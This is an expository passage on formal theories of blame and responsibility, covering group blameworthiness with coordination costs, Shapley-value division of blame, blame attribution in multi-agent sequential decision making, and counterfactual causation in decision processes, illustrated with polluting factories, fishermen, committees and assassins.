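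Replacing the fishermen's beliefs with the ones they ought to have had doesn't help, because their beliefs were reasonable and each fisherman predicted exactly what happened. Yet the fishermen as a group are plainly to blame, since they could have kept the fish alive by agreeing to take less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed this problem and called it "somewhat disconcerting". They suggested treating all the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, but left open how to do this in general.

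### Blameworthiness of a group

Treating the fishermen as a single agent ignores how hard it may be for them to agree, so Friedenberg and Halpern include the cost of coordinating. Ideally, a model would include everything the fishermen could do to coordinate, such as lobbying politicians for a legal catch limit or installing sensors to monitor each boat. Friedenberg and Halpern think such a model may be prohibitively difficult to build, so they include only the epistemic state that each way of coordinating would lead to, and its cost. Each new epistemic state is a new set of probabilities for what everyone will do and what will follow.

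Let E₁ be the actual epistemic state and E₂ one that the group G could have brought about. The cost c(G, E₂) is the cheapest way for G to bring about E₂, plus the expected cost to its members of what they then do. The group's blameworthiness relative to E₂ is

max(0, P₁(φ) − P₂(φ)) × (N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)) / N

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two states. The group's blameworthiness for the outcome is again the highest value, this time over every E₂ that the group could reach at a finite cost. It makes no difference whether the members would have wanted to coordinate. If they could have lobbied for a limit but thought it too expensive, lobbying still counts as something they could have done.

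In the fishermen's case, suppose that without sensors each would overfish with probability 0.9, so the fish are practically certain to die. With sensors, each would overfish with probability 0.05, and the chance of 10 or more doing so would be about 0.03. Sensors would therefore reduce the probability of collapse by about 0.97. With N at 100, the group's blameworthiness depends on the cost of installing them:

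| Extra cost of coordinating | Group's blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 95 | 0.05 |
| Coordination impossible | 0 |

When a group cannot coordinate, the only state it can reach is the one it is already in, so the drop in the probability of the outcome is 0. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of fishermen who share no language. They accept that these fishermen deserve very little blame, even though the fish still die.

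The group measure also changes the result in case B. If the two managers could have agreed at no cost to hold back, the pair has blameworthiness 1, though each manager has 0 when judged alone. If reaching an agreement would have cost 30 and N is 100, the pair has 0.7. For a group of one, which has no coordination cost, the formula is the same as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

Friedenberg and Halpern compare whole epistemic states, rather than just the members' actions, because coordinating can have side effects. For example, one fisherman might take the others out in a boat to make them feel responsible for the lake. The trip could reduce overfishing but also pollute the water, and both effects change the chance that the fish survive.

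### Whose beliefs, whose costs and which group

Like the degree of blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula works with any set of beliefs, so whoever applies it has to choose one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the beliefs a person should have had when judging a drunk driver who sincerely believes he is safe to drive, or a doctor who thinks a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read its warning.

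For a group, the choice of beliefs is harder. Friedenberg and Halpern write that it is unclear what a group's epistemic state would be. They allow either one member's beliefs or those that society would consider reasonable, as long as whoever applies the formula specifies which. Their example of a seven-member committee shows that this choice can change the result considerably. A bill needs four votes to pass. All the members agree that it should pass, but some have outside reasons to vote no, such as their constituents' opinions. Five vote no, and the bill fails.

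The first of the five believed that each of the other six members had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that each member who applied social pressure, at a cost of 100, would raise everyone's chance by 5 percentage points. If all seven had done so, the bill's chance of passing would have risen from about 54% to nearly 100%, an increase of 0.453, at a total cost of 700. With N at 5,000, the value that reproduces Friedenberg and Halpern's results, the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or 0.390. Other members who voted no believed different things:

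| Belief that differs from the first member's | Group's blameworthiness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.390 |
| Pressure costs 150 per person | 0.361 |
| Pressure adds only 3 points per person | 0.317 |
| Others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 |

So the committee's blameworthiness for the same vote depends on which member's beliefs one uses. A fisherman who expects the worst of the others has almost no blameworthiness of his own, but the committee is more blameworthy if one uses the beliefs of a member who expects the others to vote no, because the bill needed more help. This holds only up to a point, since pressure would achieve little if the others were almost certain to vote no.

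Costs raise a similar problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, and that the modeler partly decides what counts as a cost. If lost profit counts, a factory that earns a lot by polluting is less blameworthy than one that earns little, which seems backwards. The modeler can avoid this by leaving profit out or choosing a larger N, but the formula requires neither. In the trolley case, an agent who pulls the lever would be less blameworthy for the one death if the five deaths counted as a cost of not pulling it.

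*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) presents a system that can learn costs from data. The user can enter the value of each outcome or have the system infer it from past decisions, on the assumption that people choose an option more often when its expected value is higher. Inferring values reduces the modeler's freedom, but it can build bad habits into the standard for blame. If nearly everyone on a lake has always overfished, the system would infer that overfishing is valuable and that restraint has a high cost, and would therefore assign less blame for overfishing. The user can also adjust N to suit the situation.

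Blameworthiness also depends on which group is being judged. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that a few powerful fishermen might be able to impose fines on the rest, and so could be quite blameworthy as a group. They also require that adding members never makes a group less blameworthy, because the larger group could always do whatever the smaller one could. An accuser can therefore increase the group's blameworthiness by including more people, such as the fish merchants or the local council. Whether the added people deserve any of the blame depends on how one divides it, which Friedenberg and Halpern do with the Shapley value.

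Some philosophers would object that 100 fishermen with no organization cannot be blamed as a group. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, denies that such groups are agents, because they have no established way of making decisions and no identity apart from their members. But she cites several authors who think that people in some of these groups may still be able to act together. *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (2008) reports that Virginia Held, Larry May and Torbjörn Tännsjö all concluded from thought experiments about small groups that a loose set of people can be responsible for failing to act collectively, and it defends a similar view using a weak notion of group agency. Friedenberg and Halpern's formula requires even less, since it depends only on whether the members could have coordinated and at what cost.

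The formula has other gaps, which Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge. It allows each agent only one action and doesn't account for how far someone departed from a legal norm. In 2019 they still planned to test whether people blame groups less when coordination seems harder.

### Responsibility when the harm seems certain

Beckers rejects the zero blameworthiness that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives in cases like B. He considers two assassins who each believe that the other will shoot and that the victim is therefore certain to die. He suggests ten members of a highly trained firing squad as a more realistic version. No single shot changes the probability of death, so under the measure nobody is blameworthy. If responsibility requires blameworthiness, then nobody is responsible either, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

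His own definition, from 2023, has a causal condition and an epistemic one. The action must have caused the outcome under his Counterfactual NESS definition. The agent must also have believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

1. It would have made the outcome less likely.
2. It would have left the outcome equally likely, but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The second clause covers the firing squad. A marksman who holds his fire doesn't save the prisoner, but he avoids being a cause of the death. The same is true of both managers in case B and all 100 fishermen, so they are all responsible.

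The first clause has priority because avoiding being a cause can make things worse. Beckers imagines two assassins, each with a switch, and a bomb that explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. If the second turns on his own, he makes the explosion certain but reduces his chance of causing it from 60% to 40%, because of the way the switches control the detonators. He would have done the right thing if all that mattered was avoiding being a cause, as in an earlier definition by Braham and van Hees.

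Beckers also chose his definition of causation with groups in mind. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one bullet would have been fatal. The gang members do whatever the leader does, so if he had not fired, nobody would have. Beckers's definition counts every shot as a cause, whereas the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts only the leader's, so under it the followers would escape responsibility.

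Beckers measures an agent's degree of responsibility by adding two numbers. The first is how much the agent's best alternative would lower the probability of the outcome, which is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ. The second is how much that alternative would lower the probability that the agent causes the outcome, multiplied by a weight α. When each manager is sure that the other will pollute, each has a degree of 1 + α in case A and α in case B. Each of the 100 fishermen also has a degree of α if he is certain that the others will overfish, and he would have the same degree if there were 1,000 of them. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/91 for each of the 100 fishermen, because 90 others would have to hold back before his own choice became decisive. The value of α, like that of N, has to be chosen.

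Some experimental evidence supports making responsibility depend on expectations in this way. In a study by Kirfel and Lagnado, which Beckers cites, people held the agent who acted typically more responsible when either agent's act was enough for the outcome, and the one who acted unusually more responsible when both acts were necessary. Beckers's measure gives the same pattern. In case B, if one factory always pollutes and the other rarely does, the first can expect its own choice to decide whether the fish live, while the second can expect the fish to die anyway.

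Beckers leaves costs out of his definition because he regards responsibility as weaker than blame. On this view, Bob is responsible for Tom's death, but whether he is also to blame depends on the cost of saving Tom. The definition also does not cover responsibility without causation, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship.

Beckers disagrees most clearly with Friedenberg and Halpern about agents who can't coordinate. If the fishermen have no common language and each is sure that the fish are doomed, the group's blameworthiness is close to 0 on Friedenberg and Halpern's account, but each fisherman is still responsible on Beckers's. This is partly because Beckers is defining responsibility rather than blame. But it also matters whether one objects to the fishermen's part in killing the fish or to their failure to save them, because only the failure to save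 them becomes excusable when coordination is impossible.

Another answer, "best-effort responsibility", holds agents responsible for failing to make their best effort, regardless of their beliefs. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* explains it with three agents who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death. But voting to spare the cat could never have made its death more likely and might have saved it, so each agent failed to make the best effort and is responsible. The same reasoning makes both managers responsible in case B, whatever they expected of each other. However, this answer ignores what an agent would have to sacrifice, so it also makes Bob responsible for not dying in Tom's place. It also applies only when all agents act once, at the same time, because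 it is unclear what would count as a best effort when agents act in turn.

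## Dividing a group's blame among its members

Courts, employers and designers of AI systems usually have to respond to individuals rather than groups. If 100 fishermen have a group blameworthiness of 0.97 for the loss of the fish, someone still has to work out each fisherman's share. An equal split seems fair when everyone did the same thing, but not when one member could have prevented the harm more easily than the rest. Friedenberg and Halpern divide the blame using the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the benefits of cooperation.

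### The Shapley value

If a group forms one member at a time, a member's marginal contribution is the amount by which the group's total rises when that member joins. This amount depends on who has already joined, so the member's Shapley value is its average over every order in which the members could join.

For blame, the total is how blameworthy the members who have joined so far are as a group, which depends on what they could have prevented together. Suppose each factory manager was sure that the other would pollute, and that holding back would have cost nothing, whether a factory did it alone or by agreement with the other. In case A, either factory could have saved the fish alone, so the first to join adds 1 and the second adds nothing. In case B, both factories had to hold back to save the fish, so the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 1.

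| Order of joining | Case A: Factory 1 adds | Case A: Factory 2 adds | Case B: Factory 1 adds | Case B: Factory 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1, then Factory 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factory 2, then Factory 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value assigns each factory 1/2 in both cases, whereas each factory's degree of responsibility is 1 in case A and 1/2 in case B.

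The Shapley value does better when the agents differ. In the earlier example of a large factory and two small ones, the fish would have lived only if the large factory and at least one small factory had held back. Each factory's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But the factories can join in six orders, and the large one decides the outcome in four of them, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each small factory decides the outcome in one order, so its value is 1/6.

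*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) defends the Shapley value on similar grounds. The paper assigns responsibility to the states of a system, such as the situations a computer program can be in. The Shapley value ranks a state that matters in hundreds of combinations of size four above a state that matters in one combination of size three, while a measure based only on the smallest change reverses that ranking.

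For a group of n members, the Shapley value of member j is the sum, over every group G that contains j, of

(|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n! × (what j adds to G)

where |G| is the number of members in G. The fraction is the share of orders in which j joins just after all the other members of G. Seven people can join in 5,040 orders, but only 64 groups contain any given person, so the formula saves a lot of work. For 100 interchangeable fishermen it simply gives an equal split, or 0.0097 each.

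### Three axioms

Friedenberg and Halpern justify the Shapley value with three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Names do not matter. If two members swap roles, they swap shares.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If a member adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, the member's share is at least as large in the first situation.

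In 1985 H. Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. The argument for a pair is short. Suppose a member adds *a* when joining first and *b* when joining second. By strong monotonicity, the member's share can depend only on those two numbers. If the other member added the same amounts, the pair's total would be *a* + *b*, and by efficiency and symmetry each would get half. The original member must therefore get (*a* + *b*)/2 whatever the other adds, which is the Shapley value. For each factory, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 in case A, and *a* is 0 and *b* is 1 in case B, so its share is 1/2 in both.

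*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) sets out the axioms Shapley himself used, which keep efficiency and symmetry but replace strong monotonicity with two others. Under linearity, a member's share in two problems added together is the sum of its shares in each. Under the null player axiom, a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Under this axiom, the smaller polluter in the case Halpern left open, whose waste made no difference, gets none of the blame, because it could not have helped save the fish in any group.

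According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), linearity has the drawback of making many different problems look the same, as in the two river cases. In any group of three or more, what the subgroups achieve can be changed so that everyone's Shapley value stays the same but the order in which adding members would raise the total fastest is different.

### The committee again

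Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the blame among the members of their seven-member committee. Given the first member's beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness for the bill's failure is 0.390. She believes that she could apply social pressure and also change her own vote to yes, at a further cost of 2,000. Her own blameworthiness is 0.073.

The second member had the same beliefs, except that changing her vote would have cost her only 500. Her blameworthiness is 0.120, but the group's is still 0.390. If all seven applied pressure, the bill would almost certainly pass without her vote, so the cost of changing it doesn't affect the whole group's blameworthiness. The cost does affect the blameworthiness of smaller groups, which can't apply as much pressure.

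The third member's result is more surprising. She believed that each person's pressure would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by only 3 percentage points instead of 5. The group's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, because the group could have done less to pass the bill. But her own rises slightly, from 0.073 to 0.079. Her marginal contributions, which follow from the assumptions of the example, show why:

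| Position in which she joins | First member | Second member (cheaper vote) | Third member (weaker pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.196 | 0.298 | 0.183 |
| 2nd | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| 3rd | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.086 |
| 4th | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| 5th | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 6th | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 7th | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Average | 0.073 | 0.120 | 0.079 |

If the third member joins first, she adds less than the first member would, because her pressure is weaker. But her colleagues' pressure is weaker too, so if she joins second or third, those before her have done less to secure the bill and changing her vote adds more. If she joins last, the other six have still not made the bill safe, so her pressure helps. A member's blame can therefore rise as the group's falls, because the group's blame depends on what everyone could have done together, while hers depends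 on how much she would have added to the others' efforts.

This doesn't always happen. When pressure costs 150 per person instead of 100, the member's blameworthiness falls to 0.068, and the group's falls too. A member who thought each colleague had only a 40% chance of voting yes has a blameworthiness of 0.125. For a member who voted yes herself, the group's blameworthiness is 0.157 and hers is 0.022.

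Each of these individual figures uses a different member's beliefs, so they are not shares of a single total. Efficiency holds only within one set of beliefs. Under the first member's beliefs, the other six divide the remaining 0.317 equally and get about 0.053 each, including the two who voted yes, because she expected the same of all six. Dividing one total according to how the members actually voted requires a common set of beliefs that includes their votes.

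### Blame for lost performance

In Friedenberg and Halpern's model, each agent acts only once. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers agents that act repeatedly and share a single reward. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The team's performance is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The blame to divide is the difference between the team's performance and that of the best possible combination of policies.

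They also define this loss for each subgroup. It is how much performance the members could have recovered by switching to their best policies while everyone else kept theirs. They compare five ways of turning these numbers into blame:

- **Marginal contribution** gives each agent the loss that it could have recovered alone.
- **Max-efficient rationality** hands out as much blame as possible without giving any subgroup more than it could have recovered.
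- **The Shapley value** averages what an agent adds over all orders of joining.
- **The Banzhaf index** averages what an agent adds over all groups of the other agents, giving each group the same weight.
- **Average participation**, their own method, takes each possible subgroup, splits its recoverable loss equally among the members who matter, and averages the results over all the subgroups. An agent matters if it adds something to at least one group.

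If the death of the fish counts as a loss of 1, these methods give the following results for the river:

| Method | Each factory, case A | Each factory, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | any split of 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average participation | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Unlike the Shapley value, average participation assigns different amounts of blame in the two cases. In case A, all three subgroups (either factory alone, or both) could have saved the fish. In case B, only one of the three could have, so the factories get a third as much blame as in case A.

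The Banzhaf index always matches the Shapley value for two agents, but with more agents its shares can add up to more than the total loss. Suppose three factories pollute and it takes two to kill the fish. Each factory makes the difference when exactly one of the other two pollutes, which happens in two of the four possible cases. Each therefore gets 1/2 of the blame, and the three shares add up to 1.5 times the loss.

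All five methods assign blame based only on results, regardless of whether anyone broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the crash. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. On a purely results-based view, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame.

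### Why better behavior can bring more blame

If blame is meant to encourage better behavior, an agent should not get more blame for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this requirement performance monotonicity. If one agent switches to a policy with which the team performs at least as well, and the other agents keep their policies, that agent's blame must not rise.

The Shapley value fails this test. They prove that every other method must fail it too if it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and invariance, which is their name for the null player axiom. The proof uses two agents who each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once. The team's reward is:

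| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both play 0. The team earns 0 when it could have earned 2, so the loss is 2. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss by playing 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each agent's blame is 1.

Now suppose agent 1 plays 1 instead, while agent 2 still plays 0. The team earns 0.9, and the loss shrinks to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve the result, because the team earns 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, and if agent 1 switched to playing 2, agent 2 could add nothing more. By invariance agent 2 gets no blame, so by efficiency agent 1 gets all 1.1. Agent 1's blame has gone up from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the team's result.

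Agent 1's better action reduced the loss but also left agent 2 unable to prevent it. Agent 1 was therefore blamed for all of a smaller loss instead of half of a larger one. If it wants to minimize its own blame, it should go back to the worse action.

Average participation avoids this result by giving up efficiency. The total blame is the average loss that the possible subgroups could have recovered, which is never more than the full loss and is often much less. In this example, agent 1's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when it does better. But Triantafyllou and colleagues guarantee this only when the same agents matter before and after the change. Here agent 2 stops mattering, so whether agent 1's blame falls depends on the numbers. If every 0.9 in the table were 0.1, agent 1's blame would rise from 1 to about 1.27, even though the team's reward had risen from 0 to 0.1.

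### The gridworld and the graph

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two small simulations. In the first, two agents steer one figure across an eight-by-eight grid towards a goal. Agent 1 chooses each move but sometimes ignores the dangerous squares. Agent 2 can override it with a better move for a small penalty. Agent 2 decides when to override using an estimate of how often agent 1 acts well, and the experimenters varied the estimate's accuracy.

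Agent 2 performs best when its estimate is correct, so a method that rewards performance should assign it the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution, max-efficient rationality and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. Under either of those two, an agent trying to minimize its blame would do better to act on a false estimate. The experimenters designed this simulation to test for performance monotonicity, so it shows that the conflict can also arise when agents act repeatedly, but not how often it does.

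In the second simulation, four agents move through a graph and choose between an upper and a lower level at each step. The team gains a point if enough of them choose the lower level and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. The experimenters varied how many would have to change, from one to four. The agents also had different weights, so not every pair or trio was enough. The weights and thresholds in the experiment imply these totals, as multiples of the team's loss:

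| Fewest agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

For a team of four agents, marginal contribution assigns four times the actual loss when any one agent could have fixed the problem alone, and assigns none of it when fixing the problem would have taken two. Only the Shapley value always assigns exactly the whole loss. Average participation never assigns more than the whole loss, but it leaves 93% unassigned when all four agents would have had to change. This is a serious weakness in a method for judging teams, because failures to coordinate are often what one wants to explain.

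### When the evidence is incomplete

An investigator rarely knows the agents' policies exactly and has to estimate them from what the agents did. A wrong estimate can make an agent seem more to blame than it was. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose "Blackstone consistency", a rule that uncertainty must never give an agent more blame than it would get if everyone's policies were known. The rule is named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

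To follow this rule, the investigator considers every combination of policies that fits the evidence and gives each agent the lowest blame that any of them implies. A simpler approach uses the combination that performs best for everyone. This keeps the total blame from exceeding the true loss, but one agent can still get too much blame.

In the simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone method never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew. It was also slower, taking about 92 seconds with the Shapley value on the four-agent graph, compared with about 2 seconds for a single estimate. The blame assigned by marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality fell to zero even when the possible error was small. Of the methods that still assigned blame, average participation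 changed least under uncertainty, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total.

Assigning less blame when an agent's policy is uncertain protects the innocent, but it also protects the guilty. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that agents who expect too little blame have less reason to behave well. An agent might even gain by making its policy hard to estimate.

### Must all the blame be shared out?

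The impossibility proof gives more reason to doubt efficiency than any other axiom, and efficiency is also the hardest to defend as a moral claim. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject it, because he thought a group's responsibility sometimes can't be divided among its members.

Some philosophers also object that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share. Suppose the manager of a single factory pollutes a river and kills the fish, when he could have held back at no cost. His blame is 1. In case A, each manager could also have saved the fish alone, at no cost, and knew it. Yet the Shapley value gives each of them only half as much blame, because the other manager could have saved the fish too and didn't. If it took the pollution from 100 such factories to kill the fish, each manager would get 1/100. I find it hard to see why the other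 99 managers' failures should reduce the blame of the hundredth.

Efficiency makes more sense when there is a real total to divide. If the dead fish cost $100,000, the payments should add up to $100,000, and even where a victim can collect everything from one defendant, the defendants may later have to divide the cost among themselves. Efficiency also makes more sense when the total is a measured quantity, such as risk. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of an extreme event among the individual actions that led to it, and compares that risk with a safe baseline. Which axiom to give up therefore depends partly on whether the purpose is to divide a bill, explain an outcome or deter harm.

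One can also keep efficiency but divide a smaller total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides only the part of an outcome's probability that the agents could have avoided together, so a car is not responsible for an unavoidable risk of arriving late. This is fairer to the group, but the impossibility proof still applies because the shares must still add up to the total.

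### Newer results and alternatives

A recent result about credit offers another solution. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider a person who can produce the same piece of work in several ways, some of which rely more on other people. For example, a programmer can use someone else's excellent library or write a poor substitute. The library version is worth 1, all due to the library's author, and the substitute is worth 0.01, all due to the programmer. If credit follows contributions to the version actually built, the programmer gets 0 for using the library and 0.01 for writing the substitute, and so writes the substitute.

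They prove that any rule has this problem if it satisfies efficiency, gives nothing to people who add nothing to any version, and is submodular, which roughly means that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when considered together. Every additive rule is submodular, including the Shapley value. Without submodularity, a simple rule that works is to divide the value of the finished version equally among everyone who would have contributed to at least one version. The programmer then gets half of 1 or half of 0.01, and chooses the library.

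The same idea would fix the two-agent example above. If agent 2 still counted because it could have made a difference had agent 1 acted differently, the two would split the loss of 1.1 equally. Agent 1's blame would then fall from 1 to 0.55 when it did better. But agent 2 would get 0.55 of the blame for a loss it could not have reduced given what agent 1 did, which invariance is meant to prevent.

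Dividing blame or credit also requires deciding who counts as one agent. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) studies payments to people who supply data. If two suppliers are both essential, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers under two names, and both names are essential, each of the three names gets 1/3 and that supplier collects 2/3. The paper proves that no method can match the Shapley value on the registered names and also remove the incentive to split. For blame, the incentive in this example is reversed. A company that operates as two essential subsidiaries would get 2/3 of the blame instead of 1/2, so it would rather count as one agent.

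An alternative that takes less computation is to remove one agent at a time and measure the change, which is the agent's marginal contribution. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the Shapley value and two of its variants in teams of four to six language-model agents. Removing one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that such models process) and often ranked the agents similarly. But the rankings agreed much less on a set of simulated office tasks where two agents had the same role. Adding the second agent brought no further gain, so removing either one made little difference, but the Shapley value still gave them credit for what they contributed to smaller teams. The same problem arises in case B, where neither factory's choice matters alone.

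Research on database queries has produced another family of measures, *weighted sums of minimal supports*, which score a fact by the minimal sets of facts that include it and are enough to produce an answer. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) points out that these measures can disagree, because the properties people want from a responsibility measure do not identify a single one. Young's proof shows that three particular axioms identify only the Shapley value, but one of them requires all blame to be shared out. Anyone who doubts that requirement has no comparable reason to prefer the Shapley value.

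## Responsibility when agents act in turn and react to each other

In most of the examples so far, the agents act once and at the same time. When they act in turn, each can react to what earlier agents did. In case B, one factory's waste is enough to kill the fish. Suppose the river authority allows only one release a day. Factory 2 waits to see what Factory 1 does and releases its waste only if Factory 1 does not. Today Factory 1 releases its waste, Factory 2 does nothing, and the fish die.

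Whether Factory 1 made a difference to the fish's death depends on whether we hold Factory 2's later behavior fixed or let it change. If Factory 1 had not released its waste and Factory 2 had still done nothing, the fish would have lived. But Factory 2 would have reacted by releasing its own waste, and the fish would have died anyway.

### From a decision process to a causal model

Triantafyllou and Singla study this problem in decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of agents who act repeatedly while each sees only part of what is going on. At every step, the model contains four kinds of variable:

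- The state of the world depends on the previous state and on what all the agents just did.
- Each agent's observation depends on the current state.
- Each agent's information state is whatever it bases its decision on, such as its memory of earlier observations and actions.
- Each agent's action depends on its information state, according to its policy.

Chance can affect all four. The model gives only probabilities, so it can predict how often a card player would win after playing a different card, but not whether the player would have won this particular game. Triantafyllou and Singla answer that question by turning the process into a structural causal model, which replaces each probability with an equation that takes a random input, or noise. An agent's action, for example, becomes a fixed function of its information state and its noise. The noise terms are the outside variables, and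 their values determine the whole course of events.

To work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, the modeler changes that one action and keeps the noise from the actual run. The other agents still follow their policies, so they may react to the change. Using new noise would mix the effect of the action with the effect of luck, just as a card player who replays a hand with a reshuffled deck might win only because of a better deal.

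### Why data alone are not enough

Nobody observes the noise, and different assumptions about it can fit the same data. Suppose treatments A and B each cure half of all patients. A doctor gives a patient A, and the patient dies. Perhaps half of all patients have a form of the disease that neither treatment can cure, and B would have failed too. Or perhaps each treatment cures exactly the patients whom the other fails, and B would have worked. A clinical trial would give the same results in both cases, because no trial can show how one patient would have done under each treatment alone.

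Triantafyllou and Singla therefore add the assumption of Gumbel-max noise. Each possible result gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the result with the highest score occurs. In the counterfactual run, the random numbers stay the same and only the probabilities change. The result can then change only to one that has become more likely relative to what actually happened, a property called counterfactual stability.

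In the example, the two treatments have the same probabilities, so the assumption implies that the patient would have died under B too. If B cured 80% of patients instead of 50%, the assumption would imply a 60% chance that B would have saved the patient, while the data alone would allow any figure from 60% to 100%. When there are only two possible results, the assumption always gives the lowest figure that the data allow, which favors whoever made the decision after a bad outcome.

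### The assassin and the bodyguard

Even when the noise is known, the modeler still has to decide which later actions to hold fixed. Triantafyllou and Singla use two cases to show that both the but-for test and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition sometimes get this wrong.

In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. His policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

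If the assassin had not poisoned the water at the first chance, he would have done so at the second. Saving the victim therefore requires intervening on both actions, so the but-for cause is the pair of poisoning the water and later leaving it alone. Triantafyllou and Singla reject this answer. The pair includes the second action because of what the assassin would have done if the water had still been clean, which he never actually did. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives a better answer here because it lets the modeler hold the second action fixed as it actually happened, which makes the first poisoning a cause by itself.

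In the second case, the problem comes from freezing a later action. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine, and it works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Under the but-for test, only the assassin's action is a cause. If he had poisoned the water, the antidote would have worked, but if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, however, the modeler can hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed. The victim would then have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, so the bodyguard's choice of water counts as a cause of death. Triantafyllou and Singla reject this too, because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

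Adding a ranking of what is normal does not help. Since the assassin can see the antidote and wants to kill, putting the poison in the same drink would be abnormal. But if the modeler excludes that possibility, nobody's action, including the assassin's, is a cause of the death.

### Two requirements and a new definition

Triantafyllou and Singla draw one requirement from each case:

- **Counterfactual eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information state at that point in the counterfactual run.
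- **Actual cause-witness minimality.** The cause and its contingency, taken together, must not include more actions than necessary. If a smaller selection of those actions would also form a cause and a contingency, the larger one does not count.

The but-for test fails the first requirement in the assassin case, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition fails the second in the bodyguard case. The paper's definition satisfies both. To apply it, the modeler first finds a but-for cause, which is a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome, and then compares the agents' information states in the actual and counterfactual runs. Actions whose agents had the same information in both runs form the cause, and the others form the contingency.

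In the assassin case, the minimal set contains both of his actions. If he had not poisoned the water the first time, he would have found it clean at his second chance, so leaving it alone then is the contingency and the first poisoning is the cause. In the bodyguard case, the assassin's action is a minimal set by itself, so there is no reason to add the bodyguard's.

| Definition | Cause of death, assassin case | Causes of death, bodyguard case |
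|---|---|---|
| But-for test | poisoning the water and later leaving it alone | poisoning the wine |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | poisoning the water | poisoning the wine; putting the antidote in the water |
| Triantafyllou and Singla | poisoning the water | poisoning the wine |

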